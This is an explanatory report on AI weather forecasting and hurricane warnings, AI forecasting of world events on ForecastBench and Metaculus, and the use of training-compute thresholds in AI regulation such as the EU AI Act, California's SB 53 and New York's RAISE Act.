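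This is good evidence that AI models can predict unprecedented heat, but it covers only one year and does not test wind or rain. Wessel and colleagues cite case studies in which AI models underestimated the peak winds of storms, and ECMWF's trouble with hurricane intensity is consistent with this. A forecaster who uses a single AI forecast instead of an ensemble also faces the averaging problem, whatever its cause.

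### From forecast to evacuation: Hurricane Isaias

Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026. A week before it formed, DeepMind's model indicated that it could develop, according to The Straits Times. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

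On Wednesday 7 October, Florida's governor declared an emergency in 25 counties. At 4 p.m. Central Time, Isaias was still a tropical storm, but the NHC expected it to reach the coast as a hurricane on Friday night or early Saturday. Okaloosa County, which includes the town of Destin, asked visitors to leave by 8 p.m. that day. It ordered residents of its low-lying coastal zones to leave from noon on Thursday, according to Mundo Now's *Tropical Storm Isaias Activates Evacuations in the Gulf* (2026).

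Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. on Friday with winds of 105 mph, according to STL.News' *Hurricane Isaias Leaves 900,000 Without Power* (2026). That was 52 hours after the Wednesday forecast and 32 hours after the evacuation began. At Panama City Beach, the sea rose about 5.6 feet above its usual high-tide level.

By Saturday, officials had reported at least four deaths. Mundo Now's *Isaias Leaves Four Dead, Widespread Power Outages* (2026) gives the circumstances of three. Falling trees killed two people in their homes, one of them in Birmingham, Alabama, far from the coast. The third died in a closed garage with a running generator. None of the three drowned in the surge, the danger the evacuation addressed. The evacuation may well have saved lives, but nobody knows how many would have died without it. More computing power would hardly have helped these three, since no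 forecast can predict which tree will fall on which house.

### When a good forecast isn't enough

A year earlier, forecasters had done even better with Hurricane Melissa. Four days before it reached Jamaica, the NHC predicted its track with an error of 11 nautical miles (20 km), according to NOAA, the American agency that includes the NHC. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that about three days ahead, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly.

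Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 mph. It killed 95 people across at least five countries, including at least 45 in Jamaica, where it did an estimated $8 billion of damage, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hurricane Melissa ties record for strongest storm in Atlantic history*.

Without the warning, the toll might have been much higher. But four days are not enough to strengthen a house, and most people in Jamaica couldn't drive out of the storm's reach as residents of Destin could. People far from the storm's path also can't tell from an accurate forecast of that path whether rain will flood their village.

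Many people get no warning. In November 2026, the United Nations reported that 136 countries, or 70%, say they have an early-warning system for several kinds of hazard, up from 119 in March 2025. Countries with more complete systems have disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with weaker ones, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026). They are probably also richer, with stronger buildings and better hospitals, so the whole difference can't be attributed to warnings.

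The remaining gaps have little to do with computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than all of Africa. By June 2026, only 38 countries had a fully working system for sending alerts to every phone in an area, according to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*. In Madagascar, Red Cross staff and volunteers went door to door before a cyclone in February 2026. For countries like these, another weather station or a funded team of volunteers would probably save more lives than a finer forecasting grid.

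### Electricity and emissions

The computers themselves add a little to the danger, because emissions from generating their electricity add to warming, and warmer seas help hurricanes strengthen. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Their emissions are less certain, because they depend on which power stations supply them. At roughly the world average of 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the electricity used in 2025 would have produced about 220 million tonnes, or a little over half a percent of the world's energy-related emissions.

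Weather forecasting accounts for very little of this. Bauer and colleagues thought in 2015 that a centre like ECMWF could afford to draw at most about 20 megawatts. Drawing that much power all year would use 0.18 TWh, less than 0.04% of what data centres used in 2025. AI models need far less energy for each forecast.

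## AI forecasts of world events

AI developers now build systems that forecast elections, wars, disease outbreaks and other events that no set of physical equations describes. Most combine a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with software that makes it research a question and answer with a probability. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems do about as well as the best human forecasters. Their warnings of catastrophes are much harder to evaluate, because catastrophes are rare and because, unlike a storm forecast, a warning can lead governments to act in ways that change the outcome.

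### How a system arrives at a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its own AI bots alongside those of outside developers. To forecast whether two countries will be at war by 31 December, for example, a Metaculus bot searches for recent news and passes it to an AI model, along with the rules for deciding the question, such as whether a border skirmish counts. Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes", and tells it that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot repeats this process five times and combines the answers.

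Five runs of the same forecast might give 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 15%. The 15% may be the result of a misread article. It raises the mean to 6.4%, but the median is still 4%.

More elaborate systems split a question into parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system, from the company FutureSearch, forecast whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it estimated a 7% chance.

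Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to answer questions with it. They can use more inference compute on a question through extra searches, longer reasoning or more runs.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave, $f$, and the outcome, $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

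$$(f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a war a 10% chance scores 0.01 if there is no war and 0.81 if there is one. Always answering 50% guarantees a score of 0.25.

If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the term $p(1-p)$, which comes from chance. The other term is the forecaster's error, and it vanishes only at $f = p$, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score. Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because a set with many events whose probability is near 50% gives everyone a worse expected score.

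### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet. Some come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Software generates the other questions from databases, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two events and ask for the chance of both, one or neither.

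In 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments, answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

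One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions, and it acknowledges that this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the human baseline has not been updated. Its complaint that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" is weaker, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts about halfway through the nine days.

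Good Judgment also objects to the questions, some of which anyone could answer from a sports database. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, had already criticised ForecastBench for asking about chess ratings, which matter little to most governments.

The objection that matters most for catastrophic risk is that entrants may be copying market prices. Many see the market price before they answer, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) checked the whole leaderboard in August and found that 442 of 527 entrants had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, no entrant, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price.

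In the 2024 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast market questions less accurately when it couldn't see the market price, scoring 0.133 compared with 0.107 when it could (lower is better). Today's systems research far better, so the loss may be smaller now. But most of the threats a government worries about have no busy market, and markets can also be wrong in a crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

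### Whether more computing power gives better forecasts

Karger and colleagues plotted the models' Brier scores against their training compute. The fitted line falls by about 0.028 for each tenfold increase in compute, slightly more than the gap between the public and the superforecasters. If the line is extended, it reaches the superforecasters' score at about $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

That projection was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $9.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $8.7 \times 10^{28}$, a factor of almost 900. The relationship was barely statistically significant. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, with better algorithms and data, so the line doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Some systems later caught up with the superforecasters, but they don't show whether the projection was right, because they also use search tools and combine several models.

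The effect of inference compute is easier to isolate, because the same model can run with more or less of it. Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots in its spring 2026 tournament. Both bots in each pair used the same model, one at a standard level of reasoning and the other at a higher level. The bot with the higher level did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If the reasoning level made no difference and the pairs were independent, the higher level would win all eight by chance once in 256 tries. However, the pairs all answered the same questions, so they are not fully independent.

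Adding more forecasters helps much less. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with human professionals, while a team of all 274 bots did far worse. Adding weak bots makes a team weaker. Extra runs of a good system can cancel out random errors, but not errors that every run shares.

### Tournaments in 2025 and 2026

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the human crowd but clearly trailed a group of experts. Metaculus has run a harder comparison since 2024, between its professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, and a team of the ten best bots. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

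$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}$$

Zero is a tie. If the bots said 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score about −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
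| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots got no closer to the professionals for a year, then almost caught up with them. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. If anything, that date now looks late. However, the spring comparison used 99 shared questions, and its confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so either side could have had a modest lead. Individual professionals still held the top four places in summer.

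On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Partway through the cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported.

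The cup is weaker evidence than the professionals' series, because strong human forecasters may not have entered. But it shows how cheap it has become to build a competitive forecasting bot. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours, spent a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Why rare events are hard to score

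Suppose a catastrophe that would kill a million people has a true chance of 1% a year. One forecaster puts the chance at 1% and another at 2%. The expected deaths per year are 10,000 on the first forecast and 20,000 on the second, a difference that could easily decide whether a government pays for prevention. Yet by the formula above, the two forecasters' expected Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.0100.

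That difference is small compared with the variation due to chance. The better forecaster gains 0.0003 on the other in a year without the catastrophe but loses 0.0197 in a year with it. On 1,600 independent questions of this kind, the expected gap is only about two standard errors, so the better forecaster would win by a statistically significant margin about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,100 questions. If each were about a separate catastrophe, about 31 of those catastrophes would have to happen. With a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses, it would take about 3,900 questions.

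These numbers also assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about the same war mostly test one judgement twenty times.

Tournament results provide very little evidence about small probabilities, and the habits that win tournaments may be harmful when estimating them. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 bot tournament, 38% set a minimum and a maximum for their forecasts. These limits protect a bot from losing a season's points because it misread one article, but a bot with a minimum of 1% gives the same forecast for a risk of 1 in 10,000 as for a risk of 1 in 100.

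One way to judge forecasts of catastrophe is to test the forecasters on nearer and more common events and hope that their skill carries over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about the long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That record gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of a catastrophe.

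AI will produce a numerical forecast for almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania and the director of product at Metaculus asked its Autocast tool about a war between the US and China and about AI killing 80% of humanity by 2100. A good record of forecasting oil prices is little evidence that a tool's answers to such questions are reliable.

### Leaked answers

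Developers can test a forecasting system without waiting for events by running a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events and is meant to use only information from before they happened. A backtest can quickly supply thousands of resolved questions, but the system may have access to the answers. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search may return a page updated after the event. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably fix this.

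A small leak of answers can make a system look much better at forecasting than it is. If a system with the public's score of 0.121 had the answers to a fifth of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score would improve to 0.097, about level with the superforecasters.

Some leaks are subtler. FutureSearch found no sign in its own backtest that Claude Opus 5 knew the outcomes, but it could not rule out that the model searched more effectively because it had been trained closer to the events and knew the news of spring 2026 better. ForecastBench and the live tournaments avoid such leaks by asking about the future, but this means a ten-year question takes ten years to score. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons.

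### Forecasts that change what they predict

Karger and colleagues mention that forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic in early 2020 led to local lockdowns. A forecast like that can be right when it is made but turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a system gives a war a 60% chance, and mediators respond to the warning and prevent the war, the system gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for a 50% forecast. Training on such scores would teach the system not to give useful warnings.

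The natural fix is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a war is if nobody mediates and how likely it is if somebody does. AI has done poorly on these. In 2024, models did significantly worse on ForecastBench's combined questions, which are related to conditional ones. With those questions included, the best model scored 0.130, worse than the estimated 0.076 for superforecasters, and the gap was wider than on ordinary questions alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts it consulted expect gradual improvement.

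Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show which action to take. Wars are more likely in places where embassies have evacuated their staff, but keeping the staff there wouldn't prevent a war. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. In the game, unlike in real history, they can reload a saved position, change exactly one thing and compare the outcomes.

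### From forecast to early warning

Conflict forecasting is older than language models. In 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, published a statistical model that could distinguish countries heading for serious instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. It used only a few variables and needed hardly any computing power. But because serious instability is rare, most of the countries such a model flags will be stable. If 3 of 160 countries are heading for instability, and the model is right about 80% of each group, it would flag two or three of them and about 31 stable countries.

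Cheap AI research could help to sort through those 34 flagged countries. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. An agency could afford to request a forecast for every flagged country daily, and the model can read sources that the agency's staff can't. For one cup question, an agent from the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

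Public trials of AI forecasting have begun. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts AI forecasts about American democracy from three companies next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. It also records which questions have since resolved, so outsiders can at least check the forecasts later.

Forecasts do not by themselves make anyone act. Astral Codex Ten remarks that it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously, and Telling the Future suggests that using accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them. A minister who hears that the risk of war has risen from 2% to 4% has to decide whether the increase justifies moving troops or offering talks, and will probably look wrong either way, since there will be no war 96 times out of 100.

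### Who has bought the forecasts so far

Traders have adopted AI forecasting faster than governments. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. His co-founder turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part. FutureSearch's 6% gain on $100,000 since June is probably more typical.

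AI forecasting already costs ordinary bettors money. Veselovsky expects AI to dominate the consumer prediction markets soon, leaving people without expensive tools little chance of a profit. Governments use these forecasts too, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. Veselovsky is also "a little bit scared" that Russia or China may have better systems. There is no documented case of this, and the recorded harm so far is mostly financial.

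### Forecasting AI itself

Both human and AI forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of underestimates. Good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which works badly when progress has become much faster.

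Some experts think the errors since 2022 may amount to one large mistake counted many times, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten said that telling a forecasting system to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

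## Training compute as a warning sign for dangerous AI

Neither people nor machines have been good at forecasting what new AI models will be able to do. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore tied several rules about dangerous AI to a measurable quantity, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers who exceed a set number must, for example, test the model, publish a report or notify the authorities.

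### Why regulators count operations

The training compute of a model is a simple product:

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the peak number of operations each can do per second, $u$ is the fraction of that peak they reach, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 peaks at $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. If the chips reached a third of that for 95 days, the run used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

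A developer can calculate a run's training compute before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Tests of dangerous skills can't begin until there is a model to test. Large runs are also hard to hide. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. If those were Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would need about 140 megawatts, so the local electricity company would certainly know about the building.

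Supporters of counting the operations used to train a model treat the count as an indirect measure of danger, and they favor it mainly because it is easy to obtain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to the harm it might cause.

### What a scaling law predicts

The first of those steps has some mathematics behind it. In pretraining, the initial and usually longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers have found that, for a given training method, loss falls smoothly as compute $C$ grows:

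$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

The constant $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants $a$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to smaller models. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 21%. A developer can therefore use a series of much cheaper models to estimate the loss of one that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

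This is a prediction of average error, which doesn't determine when a particular skill appears. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that loss on a set of the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

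A small, smooth improvement in a model's average performance can look like a sudden new ability, partly because many tasks fail if a single step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. For a cyberattack or a laboratory protocol, nobody knows how many steps there are or how reliable each one has to be.

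Developers also improve models after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program and training strengthens whatever led to success. This barely changes the loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied to Pachocki with figures that appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. They compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

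| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is well behind o3. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits set partly by loss, and a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. Total training compute is a somewhat better measure here because it can include the operations used for reinforcement learning.

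### The legal triggers

Three laws now use a compute threshold, and one American executive order used to.

| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | enforceable since August 2026 | notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| California's SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | in effect since 1 January 2026 | publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; with revenue over $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
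| New York's RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ FLOP | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | publish a transparency report; the heaviest duties again start at $500 million in revenue |
| US executive order of 2023 | over 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | no longer in force | report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. An amending act of July 2026 postponed other parts of the law, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the act did not roll back anything already in force. The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments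 wanted the Commission to update it, since tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

California counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the law also applies to companies that have only "initiated the training" of such a model, so their duties can begin before a model exists. However, those duties are to disclose information. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the legislature left out requirements for safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The United States Studies Centre, a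 research institute in Sydney, counted only three models covered by the law's thresholds when it passed.

New York's original law defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. New York has since replaced the spending thresholds for developers with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, including later training applied to an existing model, according to Davis Polk. Companies that only use or host someone else's model are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance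 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The order contained the only compute threshold specifically for biological models. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but still too high to cover the protein predictor AlphaFold. A threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would probably also cover many harmless university projects.

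### Reports from cloud providers

These rules rely on developers to report their own activity. Companies that rent out computing power could provide a second source of information, and the 2023 order directed the US Commerce Department to require reports from them. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order separately required the owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power.

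A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. The number of chips and the time are enough to put an upper limit on the operations in a run. An H100 working at 40% of its peak does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 29,000 of them for 100 days, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 2,900 for the same time. Chips also exchange data constantly during training, so a provider can often tell a training run from thousands of small unrelated jobs.

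A cloud provider usually can't see what the model is learning, how good the algorithm is or what the finished model can do. If the customer splits the work between companies, each provider may see only part of the run. Developers with their own data centres have no provider to report them. The relevant runs also use a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and frontier developers probably use fewer than half of them. A 100-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would occupy about 0.15% of the world total, and a run of $10^{25}$ about 0.015%. It is plausible that runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP could be found if every large provider reports, but many ordinary commercial jobs use $10^{25}$, so reports at that level would produce many false alarms.

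Reports on large training runs would also miss much of the research that makes large runs unnecessary. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models and estimated the computing power needed to develop each one. Many of them could have been developed even if every developer had been limited to eight H100 GPUs.

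### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then a capability that takes $C_0$ operations today takes $C_0 g^{-t}$ after $t$ years. The time until it takes a tenth as many is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

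The table applies this to a capability that now takes $10^{26}$ FLOP. The last column is roughly what one good consumer graphics chip could compute in a year of continuous use.

| Yearly gain | Down to 10²⁵ FLOP | Down to 10²⁴ FLOP | Down to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |

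A legislature could just about keep up at the slow end of the range by revising the threshold every two years, but at the fast end it would have to do so twice a year. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The last column is the least reliable, and probably too pessimistic. One chip doesn't have the memory to train a large model efficiently. More importantly, some improvements help big runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at $10^{15}$ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at $10^{25}$. It cites 2025 research that attributes the vast majority of measured pretraining progress to a handful of such methods. If that is right, the requirement falls more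 slowly for someone with a few chips than for a large developer, so assuming a constant $g$ exaggerates how soon small clusters become dangerous.

Rising budgets let leading developers push more models over any fixed compute threshold, while the compute needed for a given dangerous skill is falling. A fixed threshold can therefore catch too many models, as some critics say the EU's does, and still miss dangerous ones, as others say of thresholds in general.

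### Strong models below the line

Until 2025, the simplest argument for compute thresholds was that the best language models had used the most training compute. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. An article in Transformer attributes this partly to a shortage of chips, since continuing the old trend would have tied up around half of OpenAI's supply for three months, and partly to the discovery of ways to get more performance from the same compute. Epoch expected training compute to grow again with the next generation of models.

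Anthropic has since supplied stronger evidence. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that some took much less, and that McCandlish credits better algorithms for many recent gains. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure apparently includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. Even so, on these figures most of one leading developer's models for the year fall below the threshold that California and New York set to identify frontier models.

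In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs because it was about a hundredth of the roughly $10^{27}$ FLOPs used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

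Such errors are easy to make because developers keep their compute figures secret. Most closed models of 2026 have no reliable public estimate of training compute, and even McCandlish gave no figure for any single model. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. A regulator can demand compute figures, but outside researchers, who have found many of the problems with thresholds, mostly have to guess them.

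A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute to run it. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. If its user can check automatically whether an attack works, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one success 92% of the time, with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. It lists inference compute as one of four ways to get frontier performance while staying below the threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing one.

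Distillation is another way to make a model more capable with little training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. It also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Her 2024 conclusion that fixed thresholds will probably fail seems more convincing now than when she published it.

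Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If a test finds a dangerous skill in a new closed model, defenders may therefore have only about four months before an open model has a similar skill, and the open model may have needed less compute. *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

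### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, a role that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls an initial filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that tests for dangerous skills are a burden, so it makes sense to spare start-ups whose models are nowhere near the frontier. Regulators would test every model above the threshold, and could raise it if they found nothing dangerous.

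This is a good argument for having a filter, but it depends on where the threshold is set. The threshold should be low, because testing a harmless model wastes some money, while a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official attention. When the 2024 article was published, it was reasonable to assume that dangerous skills would first appear in the models with the most compute. After GPT-5 and the Claude disclosure, that assumption is no longer safe at $10^{26}$, though it may still hold at $10^{25}$.

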